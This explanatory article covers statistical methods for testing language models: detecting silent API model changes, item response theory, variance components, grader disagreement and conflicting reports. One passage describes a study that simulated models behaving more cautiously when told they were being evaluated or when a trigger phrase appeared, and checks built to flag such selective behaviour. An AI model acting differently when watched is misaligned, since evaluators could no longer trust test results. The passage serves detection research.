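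They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Instead of the permutation test, they used a strict threshold, a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation. None of the suspected changes was on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 were on open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. The changes remain unconfirmed. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

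*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the output flips between them even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then comes up every time. The method uses up to five such prompts, with three requests each. If a tie is even and nothing has changed, three answers still agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

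An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than one false alarm a day on average. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over successive checks, each based on 800 short requests, and declare a change only when the total passes a threshold. In controlled trials, their system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

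These methods detect changes in the output, but the tester still needs the anchor items to tell whether the model has got better or worse.

### Using item response theory to detect a change

Item response theory can provide some of both. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted it to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. In their model, the probability that a model with ability θ gives the answer that the benchmark rewards on item j, such as refusing a harmful request, is

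P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Once these item values are known, a tester can estimate θ from a short test and compare it with an earlier estimate. The two tests don't need the same items, because every estimate is on one scale. Anchor items can therefore be replaced if they leak into training data.

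A 40-item test on at least one of the eight benchmarks could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models. That figure overstates how well the method detects drift, since most pairs were quite different models. Of the 41 pairs it couldn't distinguish, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same company, and the versions before and after an unannounced update are most likely to resemble those pairs.

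They also simulated something close to a change of system prompt by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every item, it raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the chance of a refusal on an item with aⱼ = 1 from 50% to 84%. The 40-item check flagged 84% of these runs. When the instruction affected only one category of harm or only prompts with a trigger phrase, estimated ability rose by 0.35 or less. A different check, designed to detect models that fail easy items while passing hard ones, flagged 90% of the single-category runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs, but it also flagged 10% of unaltered models.

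To tell apart models of similar ability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare individual answers with stored ones. Using 500 selected items, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models when they collected the answers again. The comparison needs a baseline because a service doesn't always repeat its own answers. The closest two models in their data differed on 284 of about 5,000 items, or roughly 6%. If an unchanged service's answers varied that much between runs, a 6% mismatch would be no evidence of a new model. So a tester has to collect the reference answers at least twice, before suspecting any change.

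## Estimating the variance components and planning a test

A tester who knows how much of the variation comes from items, wordings and runs can work out how many of each a test needs. Suppose a G study tests a single model on 20 debugging items in 4 wordings, with 5 runs in each cell (one item in one wording), for a total of 400 runs. Suppose also that the model succeeds on 60% of runs over the full universe of items and wordings, with the variance components below. All the figures for this model are invented.

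| Component | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Item, σ²(i) | .10 | 32 points |
| Wording, σ²(w) | .01 | 10 points |
| Item by wording, σ²(iw) | .03 | 17 points |
| Run, σ²(r) | .10 | 32 points |
| Total | .24 | 49 points |

The total has to be 0.6 × 0.4 = .24, because each result is either 1 or 0.

### From 400 results to four components

The calculation starts with four mean squares. Each measures how much a set of averages varies, multiplied by the number of runs in each average.

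- **Item:** average the 20 runs on each item, take the variance of the 20 averages and multiply by 20.
- **Wording:** average the 100 runs in each wording, take the variance of the 4 averages and multiply by 100.
- **Item by wording:** take each cell's average, subtract the averages for its item and its wording, and add back the overall average. Square the 80 results, add them up, multiply by 5 and divide by 57, which is (20 − 1)(4 − 1).
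- **Run:** take the variance of the five results within each cell and average it over the 80 cells.

A mean square combines several variance components. The four wording averages would differ a little even if wording had no general effect, because each also reflects random variation between runs and the interactions between wording and these particular items. LibreTexts' *Random Effects in Factorial and Nested Designs* gives the formula for the average value of each mean square over many repetitions of the study. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent differences used to calculate each mean square.

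| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 19 | σ²(r) + 5σ²(iw) + 20σ²(i) | 2.25 |
| Wording | 3 | σ²(r) + 5σ²(iw) + 100σ²(w) | 1.25 |
| Item by wording | 57 | σ²(r) + 5σ²(iw) | .25 |
| Run | 320 | σ²(r) | .10 |

The tester works backwards from the mean squares, starting at the bottom of the table:

σ²(r) = .10

σ²(iw) = (.25 − .10)/5 = .03

σ²(w) = (1.25 − .25)/100 = .01

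σ²(i) = (2.25 − .25)/20 = .10

In a real study the mean squares would scatter around their expected values, so the estimates would scatter too.

The table also shows how to test whether wording has a general effect. The correct test divides the wording mean square by the interaction mean square, here 1.25/.25 = 5. If wording had no general effect, the interaction alone would still make the wording mean square 2.5 times as large as the run mean square. A test at the 5% level that divided by the run mean square instead would therefore report an effect in more than a third of such studies.

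### How weakly four wordings fix the wording component

The study has 400 runs but only four wordings, so its estimate of the wording component has only three degrees of freedom. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Variance Components* (Sahai, Khurshid and colleagues, 2009) gives the distribution needed to calculate a confidence interval. If the effects are normally distributed, three times the wording mean square, divided by the mean square's expected value, follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This quantity falls between 0.216 and 9.35 95% of the time.

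If the observed mean square is 1.25, its expected value could therefore be from 3 × 1.25/9.35 = 0.40 to 3 × 1.25/0.216 = 17.4. Subtracting the interaction mean square of .25 and dividing by 100 gives an interval of about .0015 to .17 for the wording component, so a change of wording might typically move this model's success rate by as little as 4 percentage points or as much as 41. The calculation treats the interaction mean square as exact, which is a fair approximation with 57 degrees of freedom. The same method gives an interval of about .05 to .23 for the item component.

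A tester can do better with the same 400 runs by using more wordings and fewer repeats. Each design below uses 20 items.

| Wordings | Runs per cell | 95% interval for σ²(w) | As a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | .0015 to .17 | 4 to 41 points |
| 10 | 2 | .0026 to .043 | 5 to 21 points |
| 20 | 1 | .0030 to .029 | 6 to 17 points |

The middle design is probably the best pilot of the three, because its two runs per cell are enough to separate the interaction from run noise, which the last design can't do.

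Wide intervals of this kind are normal. Sahai and colleagues work through a study of mileage in which nine drivers each drove nine cars twice. They estimate the variance between cars at 2.42, with an interval from 0.93 to 12.15. Smith (1978) simulated the problem for generalizability theory in *Sampling Errors of Variance Components in Small Sample Multifacet Generalizability Studies*. In general, the precision of a component depends mostly on how many conditions of its facet the study includes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* has a case with 350,000 judgments in which the interval for the variance between systems is still wider than the estimate, because there are few systems.

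### Negative estimates

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though the true variance can't be negative. If wording had no general effect, the estimate would be negative in about 60% of studies like this one, because the wording mean square would fall below the interaction mean square. Even if the true component were .01, the estimate would be negative about one time in ten.

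Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a G study of automated essay scoring, does so before calculating its coefficients and cites Brennan and Cronbach for the rule. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), a free program for AI tests, does it automatically. Readers may then mistake the zero for a finding. In the invented study, one tester in ten would report that wording makes no difference, even though the model's success rate typically moves 10 points with the wording. Reporting the interval, or at least the original negative estimate, guards against this.

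The AIMS Foundations program can also produce bootstrap intervals by resampling the data many times and recalculating the components. It resamples only the "subjects", normally the models, and requires at least two of them. A tester with one model would therefore have to enter the items as subjects and the wordings as items. Every resample would then contain the same four wordings, so the interval for the wording component would leave out the main source of its uncertainty.

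### Predicting the error of a planned test

The D study puts the components into the formula for absolute error. With n items, v wordings and K runs per cell, the error variance of the model's average score is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(i)/n + σ²(w)/v + σ²(iw)/(nv) + σ²(r)/(nvK)

For 20 items, one wording and one run, the variance is .0050 + .0100 + .0015 + .0050 = .0215, and the standard error is its square root, .147. A tester who observed 60% would have a 95% interval from 31% to 89%.

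Most testers would calculate a narrower interval by dividing the variance of the 20 results by 20. The wording shifts all 20 results together, so it adds nothing to the variance among them, which will average .10 + .03 + .10 = .23. That gives a standard error of √(.23/20) = .107 and an interval from 39% to 81%.

The smaller figure, .107, is correct for a narrower claim about this model's success rate on such bugs with this exact prompt. The prompt is then a fixed facet, and as Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, the main effect of a fixed facet drops out of the error. The correct figure is .147 if the claim is about the model's success rate when people phrase the request in their own ways.

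### Four ways to spend 100 runs

Suppose the tester can afford 100 runs. The middle columns below show how much each component adds to the error variance.

| Design | Item | Wording | Item by wording | Run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 wording, 5 runs each | .0050 | .0100 | .0015 | .0010 | .132 |
| 100 items, 1 wording, 1 run each | .0010 | .0100 | .0003 | .0010 | .111 |
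| 20 items, each in 5 wordings, 1 run per cell | .0050 | .0020 | .0003 | .0010 | .091 |
| 100 items divided among 5 wordings, 1 run each | .0010 | .0020 | .0003 | .0010 | .066 |

The run term is the same in every row because every design has 100 runs. Repeating the same items in the same wording is the worst use of those runs. With a single wording, the standard error cannot fall below .100, however many items are used.

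In the last design each wording gets its own 20 items, so the test samples 100 items and 5 wordings. Two models can also be compared if both receive each item in the same wording. But because each item appears only once, in one wording, the results can't separate its difficulty from its interaction with that wording or from random variation between runs. A tester therefore needs a crossed pilot to estimate the variance components, and can then divide the items among wordings in the main test.

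Uncertainty in the pilot's estimates carries over to the D study. *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (2015), on ratings of classroom teaching, includes that uncertainty in the intervals for the later study. A simple way to do this is to repeat the calculation at both ends of the wording component's interval.

| Design | σ²(w) = .0015 | σ²(w) = .01 | σ²(w) = .17 |
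|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 wording, 5 runs each | .095 | .132 | .421 |
| 100 items, 1 wording | .062 | .111 | .415 |
| 20 items, each in 5 wordings | .081 | .091 | .201 |
| 100 items divided among 5 wordings | .051 | .066 | .191 |

The predicted error varies by a factor of about 2.5 to 7, depending on the design, so the pilot is a poor guide to how precise the test will be, but it is a better guide to which design to choose. Dividing 100 items among five wordings has the lowest predicted error in every column, because none of the other three designs uses more items or more wordings. The order of the two middle designs depends on the wording component, and four wordings are too few to determine that order.

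A tester can also start from the precision they want. A standard error of 5 percentage points requires an error variance of .0025. With four wordings, the wording term alone is that large, so no number of items would be enough. If each item is run once, in one wording, the test needs 460 items with five wordings, about 155 with ten, and 115 with twenty. Writing fifteen more acceptable phrasings is usually much easier than finding 345 more bugs.

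Messing tried this kind of planning on the MMLU questions described earlier. After a pilot of 30 questions, Messing used a D study to decide how to allocate each further part of the budget. The resulting plan added the remaining 170 questions first, then new wordings. Running every question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from this plan. Messing also tried running as many questions as possible once each in one wording. The error stopped falling when the questions ran out, and at larger budgets it was about double that of the D study's plan.

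### When new items are expensive

These comparisons assume that a run on a new item costs no more than another run on an old one. In practice someone has to write the new item and check it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of runs per item when each item costs c(item) to obtain and each run costs c(run):

K* = √[ (run variance × c(item)) / (item variance × c(run)) ]

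With one fixed wording, the item variance in the invented study is .10 + .03 = .13. If a new item costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per item is √(.10 × 100/.13), or about nine. The exact number matters little. For the same money, the standard error is only about 1% larger with five runs per item than with nine, and about 5% larger with three, though it is about 23% larger with one.

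Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and concluded that repeated runs were useful mainly for estimating the size of the variance components. They were less useful for improving precision, because most problems were solved on all five runs or on none. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per item. Didenko and colleagues cite a fitted model that also suggests extra runs add little precision, since increasing the number of runs from 1 to 20 raised a generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

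*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs, then uses the disagreement between runs on the same task to tighten the confidence interval. This helps most when the runs agree.

### Other ways to estimate the components

The subtraction method doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, but it is simplest when every cell has the same number of runs. The AIMS Foundations program stops with an error if any cell is empty, which can easily happen when some requests fail.

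Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, can be used when some results are missing. It finds the components that make the observed results most probable, after allowing for the tester having estimated the overall average from the same data. It normally restricts the components to zero or above. When the data are complete and subtraction produces no negative estimates, the two methods give the same results, as they do for the four components in Sahai and colleagues' mileage study.

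Messing uses REML through a one-line command in lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The estimates can be less certain than they look. In the LibreTexts example, which compares plant heights across four fertilizers and two species, lme4 estimates the variance between species at 9.2, with a 95% interval from zero to 134.

REML treats the results as normally distributed, which successes and failures are not. A logistic mixed model, the type that Keller and colleagues used, deals with this by describing the log-odds of success:

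log[P/(1 − P)] = μ + item effect + wording effect + interaction

The probability P is always between 0 and 1. There is no separate run component, because P determines the randomness of a run.

A Bayesian hierarchical model adds a prior, which is a statement made before seeing the data of how large each quantity is likely to be. The model then gives a range of plausible values for every component. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group of items towards the average of the groups, most strongly where a group has little data. The paper recommends this approach for tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where the usual formulas are unreliable.

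Partial pooling can't make up for a lack of wordings, however, so the prior strongly influences a wording variance estimated from only four of them. In one of their examples, the prior for the standard deviation between models, and between areas of ability, puts 95% of its probability below about 0.2 units of log-odds. That did little harm because they had thousands of answers. The same prior, applied to the wordings in the invented study, would imply that wording typically moves the success rate by no more than about 2 points, when the true figure is 10. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) likewise found that the choice of prior mattered most at small budgets. A tester with little data should run the analysis with two or three priors and report how much the answer changes.

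In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule deserves caution, since an interval can be wide simply because the test was small. A model tested on five items might have an interval from 20% to 90%, and it would count as equivalent under this rule to any model with an interval of 50% to 60%.

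Item response theory also works with log-odds, but it needs results from many models to estimate the difficulty of each item. With results from only one model, a tester can't distinguish an item that is hard in general from one that is hard only for that model. The theory can also reduce the testing needed to cover many wordings. Didenko and colleagues report that PromptEval estimated the spread of scores over 100 MMLU templates with only as much testing as two ordinary evaluations. The method is least informative when a model passes or fails nearly every item. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that each item contributes information in proportion to P(1 − P), so a test that a strong model nearly always passes provides almost no information about how strong it is.

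### Probability and log-odds

Variance components on the log-odds scale are not comparable with those in the invented study, which are on the probability scale. Suppose a better wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on every item. An item the model solved 50% of the time rises to 62%, one at 90% rises to 94%, and one at 99% rises to 99.4%. There is no item-by-wording interaction on the log-odds scale because the effect is the same for every item. But the probabilities rise by very different amounts, so part of the wording's effect appears as an item-by-wording component on the probability scale.

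Shares of variance also depend on the scale. When Messing refitted the MMLU data with a logistic model, the share due to items fell only slightly, from 72.2% to 71.4%, but the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Neither set of shares is wrong, but anyone comparing shares from two studies has to check that both use the same scale.

Suppose the log-odds of success average 1 over all items, with a standard deviation of 3. The model solves an item of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its success rate over all the items is only about 61%, because success rates on easy items cannot exceed 100%. To estimate how often the model succeeds overall, the tester should convert the log-odds to a probability for each item before averaging. The log-odds scale is well suited to fitting the statistical model, especially near 0% or 100%, but the D study should give its final results in percentage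 points if the claim is about a success rate.

### Testing the assumptions

A tester can treat wording as a random facet only if the wordings are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results the tester has no reason to treat any of them differently. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt as a sample from a wider universe: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates a system that retrieves documents. These differ in how much reasoning they ask for and how much information they provide. Messing would treat such changes as separate design factors, which seems better because an average over them doesn't describe any situation in which people would use the model.

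A variance component can't reveal this kind of problem, so the tester should look at the average for each wording. Success rates of 47%, 56%, 64% and 73% give a wording mean square of about 1.25, and so do three wordings at 66% and one at 43%. In the second case, the tester should read the failures under the 43% wording before estimating anything, since a length limit or a misread answer format might explain them.

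The statistical model also assumes that effects are independent. Smith and Luecht (1992), in *Correlated effects in generalizability studies*, used simulated data to show that the variance components are biased when the effects in successive trials are correlated. An extreme case in AI testing is a server that stores answers and returns them again. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that 99.8% of repeated requests had at first returned an identical stored response, which was discovered only because the logs recorded an identifier for each one. In the invented study, such a fault would reduce the run component from .10 to zero and raise the item-by-wording component from .03 to .13. The tester would conclude that the AI model was perfectly consistent and unusually sensitive to phrasing.

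If the tester finishes all the runs in one wording before starting the next, any drift in the service over time adds to the wording component. Running the cells in random order spreads the drift across all the wordings. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out such drift in their data because the providers processed the requests in batches in an unknown order.

In Messing's simulations, each of four milder violations of the assumptions biased the results by no more than 9%. But the simulations can't show whether the pilot sampled the right population. Zhou and colleagues warn that their variance components hold for one set of recent problems at a temperature of 0.3, and that repeated runs would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

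Variance components estimated for one model can be impossible for its successor. If a successor to the invented model succeeds on 95% of runs, its total variance is .95 × .05 = .0475, less than half of the old item component alone. A plan based on the old components would include far more items than the new test needs. If the tester then switches to harder bugs and success falls back towards 50%, the variance rises and a plan based on the 95% results would include too few items. The tester therefore needs a new pilot whenever the model, the settings or the kind of item changes.

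## What published decompositions of AI tests have found

Published estimates of how much wording matters differ widely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36.4% of the variance in originality on a creativity test to the prompt. The share is 2% for the school lesson ratings in *Knowledge without Wisdom* and less than 0.5% for Messing's safety ratings. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) could not estimate the share because wording did not vary on the leaderboard it analyzed.

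These percentages are also shares of different totals, as the last column below shows.

| Study | Material | Conditions that varied | What the shares divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, MMLU | 200 multiple-choice questions | Questions, models, wordings, temperatures, runs | Variance of an average score |
| Messing, AILuminate | Safety of models' responses | Responses, graders, grading instructions, temperatures, runs | Variance of an average rating |
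| Haase and colleagues | Uses for a plastic bottle | Models, prompts, runs | Variance of single responses |
| *Knowledge without Wisdom* | Ratings of school lessons | Lessons, rating tasks, models, prompts | Variance of the squared error of single ratings |
| Hardy, Reuel and colleagues | Over 4,000 models on six benchmarks | Benchmarks, contributors, architectures, deployment types | Variance of single benchmark scores, each an average over many questions |

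### Single results and averages

A share of the variance of single results can't be compared with a share of the variance of an average. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give enough detail to calculate both from the same data. They ran five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation questions, and on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated therapy sessions. The same five models then graded every answer. For GPT-5.2's answers, their estimates give these shares:

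| Source of variance | MT-Bench, single score | MT-Bench, average of 80 | MindEval, single score | MindEval, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 39% | 2% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Run | 5% | 0.3% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Grader | 21% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Residual | 35% | 2% | 51% | 3% |

The averages assume one run per item and one grader for the whole test. On MT-Bench, averaging over 80 questions reduces the item variance from 0.634 to 0.008. The grader variance stays at 0.339 because a lenient grader raises all 80 scores. A tester who saw only the first column might write more questions, although a second grader would help far more.

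Messing breaks down the variance of an average MMLU score over 200 questions and three models. Differences between questions within the same subject category account for 72.2% of that variance, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, and the choice of model for 6.7%. These shares are calculated after dividing the question component by 200, the interaction by 600 and the model component by 3. Before these divisions, which is the case for single answers, the question component is about 700 times as large as the model component. The three models had similar overall accuracy, while some questions were far harder than others.

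The choice of model counts as error here only because the target is an average over models. For a claim about one of the three models, that error term disappears, but the interaction term is divided by 200 instead of 600, so it rises from 10.5 to 31.5 in the same units. The term for questions is 72.2. Adding questions reduces both the interaction and question terms.

### The grader as a source of disagreement

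MMLU has an answer key, so graders have little room to disagree. AILuminate is a benchmark of hazardous requests, and a model grades each response as safe or unsafe. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, partly funded by the benchmark's publisher, MLCommons, the choice of grading model accounts for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. The interaction between grader and item accounts for another 16.7%, and the interaction between grader and wording for 12.4%.

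The general grader effect is that some graders are stricter than others across the whole test. There is an item-by-grader interaction when two graders pass the same number of responses but fail different ones. Graders interact with wording when new instructions make one grader stricter but don't affect another.

"Wording" here means the instructions to the grader. According to an April 2026 version of the paper, four models answered 36 requests once each, which left 141 usable responses. Three graders then rated every response under five sets of instructions, at three temperatures, eight times each. A wording share from this design does not measure how the tested models would react to rephrased hazardous requests, or how their responses vary from run to run. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline responses, such as refusals that some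 graders considered inadequate.

The grader's general effect and its interaction with wording together make up 56.2% of the variance of the average, and adding items cannot reduce either. Doubling the number of items would therefore lower the variance by at most 22%.

The April version instead divided up the variance of single ratings, and the item-by-grader interaction had the largest share, 43.9%. The later figure of 43.8% is the share of the grader's general effect in the variance of an average over 141 items. The two results are compatible because averaging over 141 items divides the interaction's variance by 141 and leaves the general effect's variance unchanged. The general effect's variance could therefore be only 1/54 as large as the interaction's in single ratings and still exceed it by 43.8% to 16.7% in the average.

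These grader shares are all imprecise, because three graders provide only two degrees of freedom. By the chi-squared method from the previous section, the true variance between graders could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to forty times it.

Graders can also favour particular models. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own MT-Bench answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, which tied it for first place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 5.99, and the panel as a whole ranked Qwen last of the five models. Two people using these two graders could therefore report very different results from the same benchmark.

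Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the graders, so that each of the five grades a fifth of the answers. This requires no more gradings than using one grader, and it cancels out differences in average strictness. In their simulation with five gradings per question, a single randomly chosen grader ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five graders share.

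The scoring method also affects how much each source contributes to the variance of scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* compares scoring methods on the same MT-Bench prompts. With a general rubric and a scale from 0 to 5, differences between the tested systems made up 4.8% of the variance. With the benchmark's own instructions, reference answers and a scale from 1 to 10, they made up 8.4%, and the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking graders which of two answers was better almost eliminated the interaction between grader and system, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

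### How more data can make an interval less accurate

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Messing checked this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three language models each graded the matches under five sets of instructions, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. Messing simulated a tester who uses only one grader and one set of instructions and calculates the usual interval from the variation between matches.

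The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More matches narrow the interval around the average for that grader and those instructions, and that average may differ from the average over all 15 combinations.

A small shift is enough to cause this. Suppose the combinations typically differ from the overall average by 1.4 percentage points. With 100 matches, the standard error is 4.9 points and the shift hardly matters. With 2,000 matches, the standard error is 1.1 points, smaller than the shift, and coverage falls to about 78%. With 20,000, it falls to about 37%.

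Messing's intervals, which allow for variation between graders and instructions, contained the true value at least 95% of the time. They were wider than this test required because they also allow for graders outside the panel of three. Averaging over graders and instructions also increased agreement with the human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders used a rating scale and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

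A developer can also exploit grader and wording noise by submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing estimates that if one grader with one set of instructions replaced the human voters, a developer who tried 27 variants would gain about 41 points on the Arena's Elo scale by luck, equivalent to winning 56% of matches against an equally good model. Averaging over three graders and five sets of instructions would cut the gain to about 7 points.

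### How much the prompts differ

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and "fluency" was the number of ideas in a response. The last row below leaves out differences between models because they are not error in a claim about one model. The fluency figure for the interaction was calculated by subtracting the published shares from the total.

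| Source of variance in single responses | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model by prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Run, as a share of the variance within a model | 17.9% | 69.1% |

The prompts in this study were more varied than the wordings in Messing's. One told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, another told it to avoid generic ideas, and a third suggested thinking across different fields. All three raised originality. The four prompts with minor changes, such as a paraphrase or added typing errors, scored about the same as the basic prompt. Most of the 36.4% therefore comes from instructions that change the task, and the share for simple rewording would be much smaller.

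Prompts had little effect on fluency because none of them included an instruction to produce more ideas. If one prompt had specified five ideas and another a hundred, the prompt's share of the variance would have been much larger.

The scoring also affects the run component. Each response's originality score was the mean over all its ideas, about 48 on average. Much of the random variation in the originality of individual ideas therefore averaged out before the analysis. Fluency was a single count, so it did not benefit from this averaging.

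The interaction was large enough to change rankings. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality under the "most creative person" prompt but as low as eleventh under others, whereas Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second under all ten prompts.

Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of the variance in originality. They resampled runs from the same ten prompts, so the interval doesn't cover the choice of prompts. With nine degrees of freedom, the prompt variance in a wider universe of prompts could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the estimate. The study also used only one item, the plastic bottle, which makes the item a hidden facet.

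*Knowledge without Wisdom* has a similar problem with its three kinds of prompt. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The researchers put the ratings and a measure of how much the pupils had learned on a common scale, squared the difference between each rating and that measure, and split the variance of these squared errors by source. The model accounted for 7% and the prompt for 2%. Combinations of factors accounted for larger shares, such as 19% for the combination of model, aspect of teaching and lesson, and 24% was unexplained.

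The 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%. The paper takes this wide range as evidence that prompting is brittle, meaning that a prompt can occasionally add a large error. I think the range is more likely to be wide because there were few prompts. The interval for the seven aspects of teaching is about as wide, from 1% to 62%.

These shares also don't measure how large the errors are on average. If every model misjudged every lesson by the same amount, the squared errors would have no variance to divide into shares, even though all the ratings would be wrong.

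### How much the items differ

The share of variance due to items depends on how varied the items are. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, items accounted for 39% of the variance of GPT-5.2's single scores on MT-Bench but only 5% on MindEval. MT-Bench covers eight kinds of question, whereas MindEval applies the same scoring criteria to every session and changes only the simulated patient, so its items differ much less in difficulty.

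*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast in how many brands models named when asked for recommendations. With five runs per question, the generalizability coefficient was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52) for five versions of one question about gifts. The coefficient is low when questions are nearly the same, even if the model's answers vary no more between runs. The two datasets also used different lists of brands, so the contrast may not be due to the questions alone. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and has withdrawn some earlier results because they came from synthetic data.

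On the leaderboard that Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied, the benchmark accounted for 43.1% of the variance, the largest share. This is mainly because some of the six benchmarks are harder than others, and it cancels out when two models take the same one. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for 8.6%, its architecture for 4.2% and its deployment type, such as chat model or base model, for 1.9%. The contributor's share rises to about 15% when the benchmark's general effect is excluded from the total.

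The contributor's share may reflect real differences in ability between models, because contributors use different training data and methods. It counts as error only if someone uses the leaderboard to compare architectures. The 15.0% residual includes any variation between runs, which the analysis could not separate out.

The top of the leaderboard was less stable than the rest. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues re-ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that adjusted for contributor and deployment type. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in that group, but only one model in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

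### What carries over to a new test

The rules for averaging apply to any test, so a tester should plan for several graders when a language model grades open-ended answers. When there is a reliable answer key, it is usually better to start with the choice of items. A tester should also expect some interaction between the model and the conditions, since it appeared with questions on MMLU, prompts in the creativity test and graders on MT-Bench.

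Variance shares from one test design do not apply to another, even for the same task. Suppose a tester gives one model the plastic-bottle task with one prompt. Based on the variance components from Haase and colleagues, runs account for 17.9% of the error variance in originality if the tester uses a single run, but 2.1% if the tester averages ten. Published studies are more useful if they give the variance components and the number of conditions behind each, because readers can then recalculate the shares for their own design.

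A new scoring method or range of prompts needs a new pilot, just as a new model does. Żatuchin tested this on three independent datasets. D study predictions held in 37 of 39 cases, but fixed recommendations for the number of runs did not transfer from one dataset to another.

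## Conflicting public reports: how much disagreement chance alone produces

Two honest testers of the same unchanged model would often disagree by chance about whether it can debug code, though readers of their reports tend to look for a cause, such as a bad prompt or a change in the model. The variance components from the invented debugging study show how often such disagreements would occur.

### The chance that two reports conflict

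Let X and Y be two reports, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Their difference is 0 if they agree and 1 or −1 if they conflict, so (X − Y)² equals 1 exactly when they conflict. The chance of a conflict is therefore the average of (X − Y)². If both reports have the same expected value μ, that average is the variance of the difference:

P(conflict) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Each report's variance is the sum of all the components. The covariance is the sum of the components that the reports share, because a hard item lowers both results if both testers use it, and so does an unhelpful wording. Subtracting leaves

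P(conflict) = 2 × (sum of the components not shared)

The invented model succeeds on 60% of runs overall. The variance components are .10 for items, .01 for wordings, .03 for the interaction between items and wordings, and .10 for runs.

| What the two testers share | Components not shared | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .10 + .01 + .03 + .10 | 48% |
| Wording | .10 + .03 + .10 | 46% |
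| Item | .01 + .03 + .10 | 28% |
| Item and wording | .10 | 20% |

Of the 48% disagreement, 20 points come from variation between runs, 20 from differences between items, and 8 from wording and its interaction with items. Testers who ask the same question in the same words still disagree one time in five.

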